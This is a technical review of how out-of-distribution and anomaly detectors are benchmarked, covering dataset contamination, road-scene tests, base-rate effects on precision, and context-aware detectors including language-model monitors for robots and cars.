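SSB-hard makes up half of OpenOOD's near-OOD score for ImageNet. If its contaminated images scored like other normal images, a perfect detector would have an AUROC of only about 79% on SSB-hard and about 90% across the near-OOD group. Progress on near-OOD images may therefore look slower than it is, because detectors have less room to improve than a maximum of 100% implies.

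The hand-checked sets avoid this problem, but EVA02-L's scores on ImageNet-OOD are still inflated because the network had already trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet-21K. Both ImageNet-OOD and ImageNet-O come from that collection, but only one of NINCO's classes does. A version of CLIP without that labelled training did worse, wrongly accepting 30.3% of NINCO images and 29.4% of ImageNet-O images with the class-name method of Adaloglou and colleagues.

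Fi-ImageNet-1k is by far the hardest of these sets. Its images come from labelling errors in ImageNet. A recent project relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues had two annotators examine each of these using reverse image search, a description by GPT-5.4 and pictures of similar classes, and a third annotator joined them to settle disagreements. They found that 962 images showed a known class and 980 were too unclear to judge. The remaining 655 showed something identifiable from outside the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled an electric ray.

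Because normal and anomalous images come from the same collection, a detector can't separate them by camera, cropping or source. But the selection also makes the images hard, since the people who labelled ImageNet had mislabelled each one, and 55% show a close relative of the original label, such as a different breed. The 65% result is therefore good evidence about lookalikes but not about unknown objects in general. With 655 images, the margin of error is under 4 points, so chance does not explain the gap.

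Negative labels, the extra words that stand in for unknown classes, helped most. Rozumnyi and colleagues used a language model to list 20 close relatives of each known class, which gave about 19,600 names. With this list, SigLIP 2, a recent CLIP-like model, accepted 51.3% of the anomalies as known. When they supplied the true names of the 522 things in the test set instead, it accepted 6.0%. The model could evidently tell these objects apart from the known classes but had lacked the right words to compare them with.

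Under these cleaning rules, an image counts as an anomaly only if it contains no known object, so a photo of a zebra in a kitchen would be removed from NINCO as contamination. Stricter cleaning therefore makes such a test set less useful for measuring how detectors handle familiar objects in the wrong place.

### Altered images of known classes

In the tests above, the normal images look much like the training data. "Full-spectrum" tests add altered images of the known classes, and the detector must accept these while still rejecting new classes. *OpenOOD v1.5* adds three groups to the normal side:

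- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, at five levels of severity
- ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the classes as cartoons, sketches, tattoos and the like
- ImageNet-V2, a fresh collection of ordinary photographs of the same 1,000 classes

An earlier version of the idea used much smaller datasets that are missing from its official repository, according to *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023).

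Most detectors lose more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC in this setting. The softmax baseline drops from 76.0% to 60.8%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The best combination Zhang and colleagues found reached 69.7%. Detectors evidently react to changes in appearance as well as to new classes.

Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure, since a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. But the classifier labelled only 54% of the full-spectrum images correctly, compared with 76% of the ordinary test images, so it mislabelled nearly half of the images the detector is supposed to accept. If a detector flags a sketch of a dog that the classifier would have labelled a teapot, its score drops even though it prevented an error. For anyone who mainly wants to catch wrong labels, a full-spectrum score would be more useful if it treated correctly and incorrectly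 labelled images separately.

Larger models are less affected by changes to the normal images. Adaloglou and colleagues replaced the normal images with altered ones and kept the same six sets of anomalies. The average AUROC of their method with a large CLIP model fell from 94.6% to 92.7% on ImageNet-V2, 90.8% on ImageNet-R and 88.9% on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-C, the share of anomalies accepted at the usual threshold nearly doubled, from 25.3% to 49.2%, a much larger change than the drop in AUROC.

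### Unfamiliar objects on roads

A driving system needs to know where the strange object is, so road benchmarks ask for an anomaly score for every pixel. Most of the models learn from Cityscapes, a collection of street photographs in which people have labelled each pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. The test sets then add objects from outside those classes. De Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2024), in *Placing Objects in Context via Inpainting for Out-of-distribution Segmentation*, compare how researchers made them:

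- **Fishyscapes Static** pastes objects from other photographs into Cityscapes images. The streets match the training data, but the objects often have the wrong size or lighting.
- **Fishyscapes Lost & Found** uses real photographs of objects that researchers placed on roads, taken with a set-up like that of Cityscapes. There is little variety.
- **SegmentMeIfYouCan** has real photographs of anomalies, with one track for large anomalies of all kinds and another for obstacles on the road. The scenes differ greatly from Cityscapes.
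- **StreetHazards** comes entirely from a simulator. The lighting is consistent, but the objects have partly random sizes and poses, and nothing looks quite like a photograph.

In each of these, a detector can respond to something other than the object's unfamiliarity. It might flag a pasted sheep because of the sheep's edges, or part of an ordinary road because the road looks unlike any in Cityscapes.

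De Jorge and colleagues tried to avoid both problems with inpainting, which replaces a region of a photograph with generated content. Their program finds the road, picks a region of it, has an image generator draw an object there, and discards the result if another model can't find the object. They made three test sets this way, with 25 kinds of object. They also inserted generated cars and people, so that a detector could not succeed by flagging everything artificial. People who compared guided and random positions preferred the guided one 43% of the time and the random one 18%, with no clear preference in the rest.

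The same program can produce training data. RPL, one of the leading methods in 2024, normally trains on Cityscapes images with objects pasted into them. The table shows its pixel-level average precision after training on pasted objects and on inpainted objects of the same classes.

| Test set | Pasted objects | Inpainted objects |
|---|---|---|
| Fishyscapes Static | 89.6% | 95.1% |
| Fishyscapes Lost & Found | 58.4% | 69.2% |
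| SegmentMeIfYouCan, anomalies | 78.3% | 68.0% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, obstacles | 94.3% | 92.3% |

The new training data improved results on both test sets that resemble Cityscapes and worsened them on both that don't, so a single road benchmark is not enough to choose between ways of training. Two other methods did not show this split as clearly. The highest scores also vary a lot between test sets. The method RbA reached 98.4% on the obstacle track, while its 78.9% on Lost & Found was the best result there.

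Pixel-level scores favour large objects. Suppose a frame contains a sofa covering 9,800 pixels and four bricks covering 50 pixels each. A detector that marks the whole sofa and none of the bricks has found 98% of the anomalous pixels but only one of the five objects. Object-level scoring groups neighbouring flagged pixels into regions, matches the regions with the real objects and counts the objects found. It requires a threshold and a rule for how much overlap is enough, and changing the rule can change how detectors rank.

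Pixel scores also don't distinguish scattered false alarms from clustered ones. At a threshold that catches 95% of anomalous pixels, RbA wrongly flagged 0.04% of normal pixels on the obstacle track, or 400 in every million. These would be easy to filter out if they were scattered singly, but if they formed one patch, they could look like an obstacle in every frame.

Even with perfect scoring, these benchmarks would mostly measure whether a detector notices unfamiliar objects. De Jorge and colleagues deliberately put their unfamiliar objects in plausible positions, to avoid scenes such as a cat floating in the air. Road scenes in which only the arrangement of objects is strange need other tests.

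### Vision-language models

Vision-language models are trained on pictures of almost everything, so a test can't simply borrow classes that are new to them. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses common objects and redefines "out of distribution" to mean that an object has little to do with the picture's main subject or has an unusual form.

To find such objects, they use CLIP-like models that score how well a name fits an image. In theory, the score tracks pointwise mutual information:

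PMI(x, c) = log [ p(x, c) / (p(x) p(c)) ]

Here x is the image and c is a description of the object. The value is high if the image and the description occur together much more often than by chance. Lin and colleagues look for objects that are present in an image but score unexpectedly low. If several models agree, the object goes into the "hard" group, and if they disagree, it goes into the "simple" group. People then check the results. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items (22,000 simple and 18,000 hard), plus questions on counting objects and reasoning about them.

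Lin and colleagues tested ten models on *OODBench* and report a notable drop in performance compared with ordinary items, even though the kinds of object are common. This is useful evidence that models can struggle with familiar objects, but the benchmark tests recognition, not detection. The model answers a question about the image and never has to say that anything is unusual. In the older vocabulary, most of the items are closer to covariate shift than to semantic shift, since the classes are known.

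The selection method also mixes objects that are out of context with objects that are hard to see. CLIP may give a cup a low score because it is in a forest, or because it is tiny, half hidden or in the background of a busy kitchen. A drop on *OODBench* is therefore hard to attribute to context without separate labels for size, visibility and setting. Many vision-language models also use an image encoder trained the way CLIP was, so choosing items that CLIP-like models score badly may select for weaknesses they share. ImageNet-O has a similar bias against ResNet-50.

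### How rare anomalies change the picture

In OpenOOD's ImageNet tests, SSB-hard supplies 49,000 anomalies to go with 45,000 normal images. Few cameras see anything like that. The share of alarms that are correct, called precision, depends on the share of anomalies π, the share of anomalies caught t and the share of normal images wrongly flagged f:

precision = πt / [πt + (1 − π)f]

Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is anomalous and that a detector catches 95% of anomalies but also flags 5% of normal frames. In a million frames, it would catch 95 of the 100 anomalies and wrongly flag 49,995 of the 999,900 normal frames. Its precision, the share of flagged frames that are anomalous, would be 0.19%. With SSB-hard's mix of normal and anomalous images, the same detector would have a precision of about 95%.

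This detector is excellent by the standards of the field. If the scores of normal and anomalous frames both followed bell curves of the same width, its AUROC would be 99%, higher than most of the figures in this literature. At 10 frames a second, it would still raise about 30 false alarms a minute. For half of its alarms to be correct, it could flag at most about one normal frame in 10,500.

| Normal frames wrongly flagged | False alarms per million frames | Precision |
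|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.19% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |

Real systems can do somewhat better by combining frames. An anomaly usually stays in view for a while, so a system could respond only after flagging several frames in a row, which removes isolated errors. This helps less with a puddle or a poster that the detector misjudges in every frame, and it delays the response, as Uber's one-second pause did.

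For rare anomalies, the performance that matters is at false-alarm rates far below 5%. AUROC averages over all false-alarm rates, so it depends little on performance in that range. A small test set can't measure it either. On 1,000 normal images, a detector with a long-run false-alarm rate of 0.01% will most likely flag none of them, and so will a detector with a tenth of that rate.

### Settings tuned on the test data

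Many detectors have settings, such as how many activations to remove. Zhang and colleagues point out that choosing the values that give the best test score makes the results too optimistic, and they list several well-known early methods that were tuned this way. Some training sets had a similar problem. In the original version of OpenOOD, the outliers available for training shared classes with the test anomalies, which turned the task into ordinary classification.

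*OpenOOD v1.5* reserves separate images for tuning. For ImageNet, these are 5,000 normal photographs and 1,763 images from OpenImage-O whose classes do not appear among the test anomalies. This is an improvement, but the rest of OpenImage-O is one of the far-OOD test sets, so the anomalous tuning images still come from the same source as some of the test images.

Not all tests follow the stricter rules. Mondal and colleagues followed OpenOOD's rules in their OpenOOD tests. But in a second set of tests, adopted from earlier work on the same kind of method, they tuned PLF on the CIFAR test images and on part of iSUN, a scene collection that is also one of the test sets. PLF has only seven settings, so the benefit may be small, but the published scores don't show how large it is.

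The bias can also favour competing methods. Guglielmo and Masana's method has no settings to tune, and they compared it with others at their best settings, which makes its lead on newer networks more convincing.

When anomalies are the positives, computing FPR95 requires a labelled sample to find the threshold that detects 95% of anomalies. Someone installing a detector has plenty of normal images but few or no anomalies. They can choose a threshold that accepts 95% or 99.9% of normal images, but they can't know how many anomalies it will miss.

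### Holding out one class

Taking anomalies from another dataset lets a detector exploit differences between the datasets. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out two once-popular test sets because their images contain obvious resizing artefacts, which made detection trivial. A common alternative is to divide a single dataset, so that all the images come from the same source. For example, researchers train on nine of CIFAR-10's classes, treat the tenth as the anomaly, and repeat this for each class.

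Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, show that treating nine classes as normal and the tenth as anomalous can make for a badly flawed test when the detector gets no class labels. The nine normal classes form a broad mixture, and the tenth may lie in the middle of it. For example, a simple detector might score images by their distance from the average normal image. If cats are the anomalous class and happen to be close to that average, while aeroplanes and ships are far from it, the detector will rank cats as more normal than most of the normal images, and its AUROC will be below 50%.

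The study ran three standard detectors on three ten-class datasets: Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and Imagenette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet). The detectors used either raw pixels or embeddings from a network trained to compress and rebuild the normal images. As a warning sign, the study measured "leakage", the average share of an image's nearest neighbours that belong to a different class. With ten equally sized classes and no grouping by class at all, leakage would be about 90%.

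| Dataset | Representation | Leakage | Tests with AUROC below 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | pixels | 24% | 3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | embeddings | 23% | 23% |
| CIFAR-10 | pixels | 76% | 43% |
| CIFAR-10 | embeddings | 79% | 50% |
| Imagenette | pixels | 78% | 43% |
| Imagenette | embeddings | 84% | 50% |

In close to half of the tests on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the detector rated anomalous images as more normal than normal ones. Reversing the scores would not help, because it would reverse the correct rankings in the other tests, and in practice nobody knows in advance which kind of anomaly will appear. Ascárate and colleagues conclude that results from such splits are weak evidence of a general ability to detect anomalies.

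The conclusion holds for the set-ups they tested, but it is less clear whether leakage is a good warning sign. The table has only six rows, and most of the pattern comes from the difference between Fashion-MNIST and the other two datasets. Within Fashion-MNIST, switching from pixels to embeddings slightly reduced leakage but raised the share of reversed results from 3% to 23%. The representations are also weak by current standards. CLIP embeddings group images by class far better than pixels do, so they might give stable results on the same splits. That would support Ascárate and colleagues' broader point that a score from this protocol depends as much on the representation as on the detector.

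### Benchmarks defined by application

Röchner, Kammler and colleagues (2025), in *We Need to Rethink Benchmarking in Anomaly Detection*, argue that averaging results over many unrelated datasets is a mistake. To make the point, they wrote a deliberately crude detector that scores each item by the share of its features that fall below the 5th or above the 95th percentile of the normal data. On ADBench, a collection of 57 datasets from many fields, it had the second-best average rank of five methods, ahead of two based on neural networks. Yet it can't detect a point in the middle of a ring of normal points, because neither of the point's coordinates is extreme.

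This small test compared the crude detector with only four others at their standard settings, and the differences between the five were not statistically significant. ADBench also consists largely of numerical tables, so the result doesn't apply directly to photographs. But the same thing happens with images whenever one average combines easy and hard anomalies, as the near-OOD and far-OOD columns for OpenOOD show.

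Röchner and colleagues propose organising benchmarks by scenario. A scenario is a group of applications that place the same demands on a detector, even if they come from different fields. The people who know an application translate it into a list of properties:

| Property | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Type of anomaly | global, local, clustered, contextual or sequential |
| Share of anomalies | under 1%, 1–5%, over 5% |
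| Data | tables, time series, images, text, graphs |
| Labels for training | none, some, full |
| Processing | real time or in batches |
| Priority | precision, recall or specificity |

Monitoring patients in intensive care, for example, fits a scenario that requires real-time processing and high recall. Finding flaws in photographs of manufactured parts fits one in which the detector trains only on normal examples, processes images in batches, and scores every pixel. Each scenario gets its own datasets and metrics. To keep the number of scenarios manageable, Röchner and colleagues would create one only if it covers enough applications, and would consider merging scenarios in which detectors perform alike.

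This would address several of the problems above. A benchmark for road cameras would have to state how rare anomalies are and use a metric suited to that rarity. But the proposed categories are still too coarse for this. "Under 1%" includes both 1 frame in 200 and 1 in 10,000, and the second requires a false-alarm rate about 50 times lower for the same precision.

The list gives contextual and sequential anomalies their own category, so the okapi and the runner on the highway would be tested separately. But it doesn't cover what the context is or whether the photograph shows it. Röchner and colleagues allow additions to the list, and a scenario for context-dependent anomalies would need at least one new item, specifying which parts of the context the detector receives.

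## How can a detector judge whether something fits its scene?

To judge whether an object fits its scene, a detector must compare what is there with what the scene should contain. Early detectors based these expectations on counts from labelled photographs. Later ones learned them with neural networks or used the general knowledge in a language model. An invented scene, a bathroom with a toilet, a sink, a toothbrush and a toaster, can show how several of these detectors work.

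### Counting what appears together

*Context Models and Out-of-context Objects* (Choi, Torralba and Willsky, 2012) describes a model that learned from 4,367 labelled photographs which of 107 kinds of object tend to appear together. Toilets often appear with sinks, and sinks with refrigerators, but all three in one room would be strange, so counting pairs is not enough. The model therefore includes 26 unlabelled hidden variables, many of which came to represent kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets. If a toaster appears in a bathroom, the toilet and toothbrush make a kitchen unlikely, so the sink does little to make the toaster more likely.

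A second part of the model deals with support, meaning what an object rests on. For each pair of objects, Choi and his co-authors counted how often one rests on the other when both appear in a photograph. If 80% of the cars photographed with a road rest on it, a car on a road has a 20% chance of violating support. If only 5% of cars appear with nothing visible beneath them, a car in mid-air has a 95% chance of violating it. The detector uses the larger of the probabilities for support and co-occurrence violations.

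Given correct labels and outlines for every object, the anomaly detector ranked a misplaced object first in 118 of 161 unusual photographs. It did much worse with the output of a real object detector. With that output, only the model of support clearly beat the crude rule of picking whichever object the object detector was most confident about, and most of the other context models did no better than the rule. The rule worked fairly well because photographers had often made the strange object the main subject.

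Expectations about what belongs in a scene can remove mistaken detections, such as a refrigerator floating above a street, but they also tend to remove correct detections of misplaced objects. The detector therefore has to distinguish objects that are really out of place from detection errors.

### Two labels for one object

*Detecting out-of-context objects using contextual cues* (Acharya, Roy and colleagues, 2022) presents GCRN, a system that labels each object twice. One label comes from an ordinary classifier that uses only the pixels inside the object's box. The other comes from a network that predicts the object from the labels, positions and sizes of the other objects, using a graph in which every object is a node connected to its neighbours. The two labels should agree if the object fits its scene, so GCRN treats a conflict between them as a sign that it doesn't.

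The anomaly score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two predictions, which is zero when they are identical. If p is the prediction from appearance and q the one from the neighbours, it is

KL = Σ p ln(p/q)

with the sum running over the possible labels. In the bathroom, with invented probabilities, it works like this:

| Object | From appearance | From neighbours | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
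| Sink | sink 90%, bowl 8%, toilet 2% | sink 80%, bowl 5%, toilet 15% | 0.10 |
| Toaster, recognised | toaster 90%, hair dryer 5%, cup 5% | toaster 2%, hair dryer 58%, cup 40% | 3.2 |
| Toaster, mistaken for a hair dryer | toaster 5%, hair dryer 90%, cup 5% | toaster 2%, hair dryer 58%, cup 40% | 0.34 |

The toaster stands out clearly as long as the classifier recognises it. If the classifier labels it a hair dryer, the two predictions mostly agree and the anomaly almost disappears. Conversely, a sink misclassified as a boat would trigger a false alarm.

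GCRN's performance depends heavily on recognition. On photographs with pasted objects, its AUROC fell from 0.980 with correct boxes and labels to 0.897 when it had to predict the labels, and to 0.771 when it also had to find the objects. The contextual relations it learned also transferred poorly. After training on photographs, it reached an AUROC of only 0.709 on Bomatter and colleagues' rendered rooms, even with correct labels.

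Acharya and colleagues' detector was better at noticing objects in the wrong kind of scene than objects of the wrong size. For example, it missed an enlarged backpack outdoors. A flat image doesn't directly show whether a backpack is huge or just close to the camera, and the researchers suggest that depth measurements would help.

### Knowledge from outside the photograph

In *Context-Dependent Anomaly Detection with Knowledge Graph Embedding Models*, Vaska, Leahy and Helus (2022) treat the problem as link prediction, which estimates how likely a missing link in a knowledge graph is to be true. A knowledge graph stores facts as links between things, such as the fact that toasters are found in kitchens. Their graph has two kinds of link, "Located Near" between objects and "At Location" between an object and a room. They built it mostly from the labels of household photographs, with a few links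 from ConceptNet, a public collection of common-sense facts.

A model learns a list of numbers for each object and room, and uses these to score any possible link. The anomaly score of an object o is

z(o) = −α × (average link to the other objects) − (1 − α) × (average link to the likeliest rooms)

where α sets how much the objects count compared with the rooms. Suppose the toaster's links score 0.1 with the toilet, 0.2 with the toothbrush and 0.6 with the sink, an average of 0.3. If the toilet, the toothbrush and the sink average 0.6 or more, the toaster is the worst match and the system picks it. The high score with the sink comes from kitchens, so a bathroom containing only a sink and a toaster would give the system little reason for suspicion.

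The method picked the right object in 80.7% of lists that averaged about 20 objects. It worked best with α = 1, which ignores the room. The system guessed the room from the same list of objects, so the guess added no new evidence, and its first choice of room was right only 58.9% of the time.

The test was fairly easy in other ways. Vaska and colleagues added each anomaly to a list of labels rather than to a picture, so the system never had to recognise anything. Every list contained exactly one anomaly, so the system also never had to decide that a room was normal. An object counted as anomalous if it appeared in none of the collection's photographs of that kind of room, so a simple table of which objects had appeared in which rooms would probably do well too, if it were given the kind of room.

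A language model offers a much broader source of expectations about what belongs in a scene. In *Zero-Shot Detection of Out-of-Context Objects using Foundation Models*, Roy, Cobb and colleagues (2025) argue that context ranges from very common to very surprising, and that a single dataset may not reflect what people consider normal. Their system combines GPT-4 with a model that captions images and another that fills in parts of them. Without training on the test collections, it reached about 87% and 91% accuracy on two of them.

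This removes the need to count how often toasters appear in bathrooms, but recognition is still a weak point. GPT-4 can't flag a toaster that the caption leaves out, and a captioning model may well omit or misname an object that is unusual for the scene.

### CC-CLIP

Mishra and colleagues try to avoid lists and captions. Their detector, CC-CLIP, produces three embeddings of the same photograph, intended to represent the subject, its surroundings and the whole scene. All three come from one CLIP model whose original weights stay fixed, but each has its own small trainable modules in the first six layers, which slightly adjust CLIP's intermediate results.

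During training, each branch learns to match a different phrase. For a runner, these are roughly "a photo of a person running", "a scene with person running surroundings" and "a photo of a person running in a highway". Training also penalizes similarity among the three embeddings, because they became almost identical without this penalty.

The detector also compares the image with two text embeddings. The normal embedding, t₀, comes from phrases such as "a [subject] in a typical environment", and the anomalous one, t₁, comes from phrases such as "a [subject] in an unsafe context". CC-CLIP adjusts CLIP's text encoder so that t₀ and t₁ point in clearly different directions while still referring to the same subject.

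It then combines the three image embeddings z_b with attention, a method that calculates how much weight to give each of several inputs:

α_b = softmax(q · k_b / √d)

z = α_subject z_subject + α_context z_context + α_scene z_scene

Here q is computed from the anomalous anchor, k_b from each branch's embedding, and d is their length. The weights α_b add up to 1 and can differ from image to image. The final score is

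s = σ(sim(z, t₁) − sim(z, t₀))

where sim is cosine similarity and σ squeezes the difference into a number between 0 and 1. A score of 0.5 means that the image matches both anchors equally well, and higher scores mean that it matches the anomalous one better.

The ablations, in which Mishra and colleagues add or remove parts of the system, suggest that every part helps:

| Version | AUROC |
|---|---|
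| CLIP without changes | 41.2% |
| With the three branches | 65.5% |
| With the branches and adjusted anchors | 72.4% |
| Full system, with attention | 80.2% |
| Full system, same phrase for every branch | 66.2% |
| Full system, no penalty for similar branches | 72.8% |
| Subject branch only | 63.2% |
| Whole-scene branch only | 60.5% |
| Context branch only | 58.9% |

These figures are for real photographs, although the system trained only on generated images, which included labelled anomalies. Training on normal images alone lowered AUROC by about 10 points, to 70.4%. The runner, the paper's opening example, was the hardest of the 15 categories at 70.5%.

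The branches may not represent what their names suggest. The phrase for the context branch names the subject but not the setting, so training pushes a runner on a track and a runner on a highway towards the same phrase. Only the whole-scene branch learns from phrases that name the setting. The subject branch also performs best of the three on its own, although it should do little better than guessing if it represents only the runner and runners look much alike in normal and anomalous photographs.

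CC-CLIP also needs the name of the subject at test time. A road camera would need another system to supply the name, and that system could make the same kind of recognition errors that hurt GCRN. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their formulation assumes one dominant subject, so it does not cover anomalies that arise between two objects, such as a candle beside petrol.

### Does a single embedding lose the context?

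Mishra and colleagues justify the three branches with a proposition. Let g(a, c) be a photograph of subject a in context c, φ the function that turns it into an embedding, and h(a, c) the correct label. If

φ(g(a, c)) = φ(g(a, c′)) but h(a, c) ≠ h(a, c′)

then no detector that uses only the embedding can be right about both photographs. The proof is short. The detector receives the same numbers twice, so it must give the same answer twice, and one of the answers is wrong.

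This is true of every representation, including CC-CLIP's. It is a reason to avoid collisions, but it doesn't show that using a single embedding for the whole image causes them. An embedding consists of hundreds of numbers, so two different photographs will almost never have exactly the same one. Mishra and colleagues extend the conclusion to embeddings that are merely close, which doesn't follow. If the embedding of every highway photograph differs from that of its track counterpart by a small amount in the same direction, a classifier can separate them perfectly.

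Their evidence of a collision is a plot of 1,026 photographs in which CLIP's embeddings of normal and anomalous images overlap. The plot uses t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two while trying to keep near neighbours together. Such a plot can easily hide a small but consistent difference between normal and anomalous images if subject, colour and camera angle account for most of the variation. Balachandran found this kind of information in other networks, where a classifier trained with labels could use it but detectors without labels could not.

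Unmodified CLIP's AUROC of 41.2% is also evidence that the information is present. With this many photographs, the AUROC of a score unrelated to the labels would usually fall within about 3.5 points of 50%. CLIP's was well below that because it tended to rate the normal photographs as more anomalous, so something in its embeddings is related to the labels. Reversing its score would give an AUROC of 58.8%, better than three of the six adapted CLIP detectors in the same comparison.

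That doesn't prove that CLIP represents context. CLIP could be responding to other differences in the anomalous photographs, such as their style or how often each subject appears. Acharya and colleagues report an even lower AUROC of 0.043 for classifier confidence on pasted objects, which may mean only that the pasted objects were unusually easy to recognise. A fairer test would be to train a classifier on CLIP's unmodified embeddings, using the same labelled images that CC-CLIP received. If it performed near chance on new subjects and settings, the embeddings would probably lack the necessary information.

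Separating subject from context would still not be enough. Whether CC-CLIP's score exceeds 0.5 depends on a sum with one term per branch. Suppose there were only two branches, one representing only the subject and the other only the setting. To flag a runner on a highway but not on a track, the highway's term must be larger than the track's. Flagging a car on a running track but not on a highway requires the opposite, so the model can't do both. Attention doesn't solve this, because it only rescales each branch's own term before the terms are added.

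CC-CLIP avoids the problem by recombining the subject and the setting in two ways. Its whole-scene branch can represent combinations of the two, and its anchors include the subject's name, so a highway can count as abnormal for a runner but normal for a car. The ablations are good evidence that this design is useful, but the proposition does not explain why.

### Should detection always depend on context?

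Wilkinghoff and colleagues argue more broadly that a detector should first infer the conditions under which an observation arose, then judge how unusual the observation is under those conditions. They also argue that it should keep these two tasks separate. A heart monitor, for example, can use an accelerometer to tell whether the wearer is exercising, but the accelerometer cannot show that the heart is healthy.

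A detector must infer the right context for an observation, because trying every possible context doesn't work. If it accepts anything that fits at least one context, it will accept a runner on a highway, because runners fit tracks. It will reject nearly everything if it requires an observation to fit every context.

Wilkinghoff and colleagues answer three objections with arguments rather than experiments. One objection is that a model trained on all the data together already captures context in its shared embedding. They reply that such training doesn't guarantee that the model keeps context separate from the behaviour being assessed. This is a good reason not to use the model's overall probability as a score, but it doesn't show that the model lacks the information. If a model gives accurate probabilities for both the setting and the combination, dividing the combination's probability by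 the setting's gives the conditional probability the detector needs. In the earlier road-camera example, snow days made up 1% of images and snowploughs on snow days made up 0.3%, so the probability of a snowplough given a snow day is 0.3/1, or 30%.

Another objection is that modelling context explicitly is complicated and requires data from every condition. One reply is that ignoring context only shifts the work to manual threshold changes and repeated retraining. That is often true, but the data problem remains. Ten kinds of place, four kinds of weather and six times of day make 240 combinations, so 24,000 images would average only 100 per combination, and some combinations would have none. A model can share what it learns between similar conditions, but this relies on assumptions about which differences matter.

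The most serious objection is that large models learn context by themselves. Wilkinghoff and colleagues answer that a bigger model still only models p(x), the overall distribution of the data, so it may describe the data perfectly without being any better at finding what is unusual for a particular context. They add that anomalies are rare or absent in training, so the model has to infer the context from normal examples alone.

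This objection applies to a generative model trained on one camera's normal images, but much less to language models and vision-language models. These learn to predict each word from the words before it, and often from an image as well, so their training is conditional from the start. Their training text also describes many things going wrong. Roy and colleagues' system shows that such models can apply this knowledge without being trained for the task. In Mishra and colleagues' own comparison, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, reached an AUROC of 73.1% when asked only to rate how normal each photograph was. It beat every earlier CLIP-based detector, although those had been trained on the task.

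A model that has learned what is normal for a scene may still fail to report an exception. Tests by Ma and colleagues showed that a model's learned expectations can override what the picture shows, so learning very well what belongs in a bathroom could itself cause a model to miss a toaster there.

Making a model larger also can't supply facts that are missing from its input, such as a museum's opening hours. But an operator can add those facts to a language model's prompt, so the model can take context into account without any special architecture. The position is therefore more convincing as advice about what information to give a detector than as an argument for a particular kind of model.

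"Always" is too strong, as Wilkinghoff and colleagues partly concede. Some things are wrong under all conditions, and for these they say a simpler, unconditional detector may be better. They also point out that the context itself can be anomalous. A fire engine is normal beside a burning building, but a detector that treats the fire as background would miss the more important problem.

### Language models as monitors for robots

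Passengers in Tesla cars have seen the software react to traffic lights carried on the back of a truck, and brake for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, use these cases to argue that checking each component is not enough. The camera software arguably worked correctly, since there really were traffic lights on the truck, and the mistake was to treat them as signals.

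They rebuilt both situations in a driving simulator and added a third in which something strange, such as an elephant or a boat, appeared in the next lane. Twice a second, an object detector turned the camera image into a list of phrases such as "a stop sign on a billboard". A language model then reasoned step by step about whether anything on the list could cause the car to make a mistake.

| Monitor | Anomalies caught | Ordinary moments flagged |
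|---|---|---|
| Language model | 92% | 22% |
| Language model, perfect descriptions | 100% | 8% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 48% | 21% |
| Uncertainty of the object detector | 30% | 7% |

The scoring favours monitors that raise many alarms, because an anomaly counted as caught if the monitor flagged it at any moment while it was in view, whereas each ordinary moment counted separately. A monitor that raised alarms at random 22% of the time would catch 92% of the anomalies that stayed in view for ten checks, or five seconds. Real alarms tend to come in clusters, which weakens the effect, but the first row is still not very strong evidence. The second row is stronger evidence, because random alarms at that row's alarm rate would catch only about 57%.

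The gap between the first two rows also shows how much harm poor descriptions do. The object detector often reported things "on a billboard" when there was no billboard. The language model had only the text, so it could not detect such errors. When Elhafsi and colleagues tested how well different monitors detected the object detector's mistakes, the language model caught 9% and the uncertainty measure caught 80%, with similar false alarm rates. The two kinds of monitor are therefore better used together.

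A second experiment used a simulated robot arm that put coloured blocks into bowls. The language model flagged 86% of distracting objects that resembled a block or bowl and 16% of those that did not, which was close to human judgement. But the arm failed in about 30% of trials even with no distracting object, often for no visible reason, so spotting what would confuse a person was only a rough guide to when the robot would fail.

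Language models can also be too slow. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) measured the delays of several models. The two GPT models ran remotely, and the others ran on a small computer suitable for a drone. The last column adds how far a car travels at 45 mph during each delay.

| Model and task | Average delay | Distance at 45 mph |
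|---|---|---|
| MPNet, makes an embedding | 0.028 s | 0.6 m |
| Mistral, makes an embedding | 0.32 s | 6 m |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, reasons in steps | 3.1 s | 62 m |
| GPT-4, reasons in steps | 18.9 s | 380 m |

These delays date from 2024. At the time, even with the faster of the two reasoning models, Uber's test car would have travelled more than the 42 metres it needed to stop before the model responded.

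One approach uses two models. The fast one turns a description of the scene into an embedding and compares it with stored embeddings of normal experience. If none is similar enough, it raises an alarm and calls the slow model, which classifies the anomaly as dangerous or harmless. The fast check is an ordinary distance-based OOD detector, but because it works on phrases such as "icy helipad", it can detect unusual combinations of familiar things. In tests on written scenarios, it was more accurate than asking GPT-4 directly, provided the stored experience covered enough of what was normal. In the slow stage, GPT-4 called for action in 89% of dangerous anomalies and 10% of harmless ones.

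The robot also has to stay safe while it waits for the language model. In a simulated delivery, a drone continually planned routes to its target and to two safe landing places. After an alarm, it followed a path shared by both landing routes for as long as the model might need, usually slowing down and descending. It reached the landing place the model chose in all 500 scenarios. A planner that ignored the delay did so in 23% of them, and one that looked for a safe route only after the model's decision did so in 15%.

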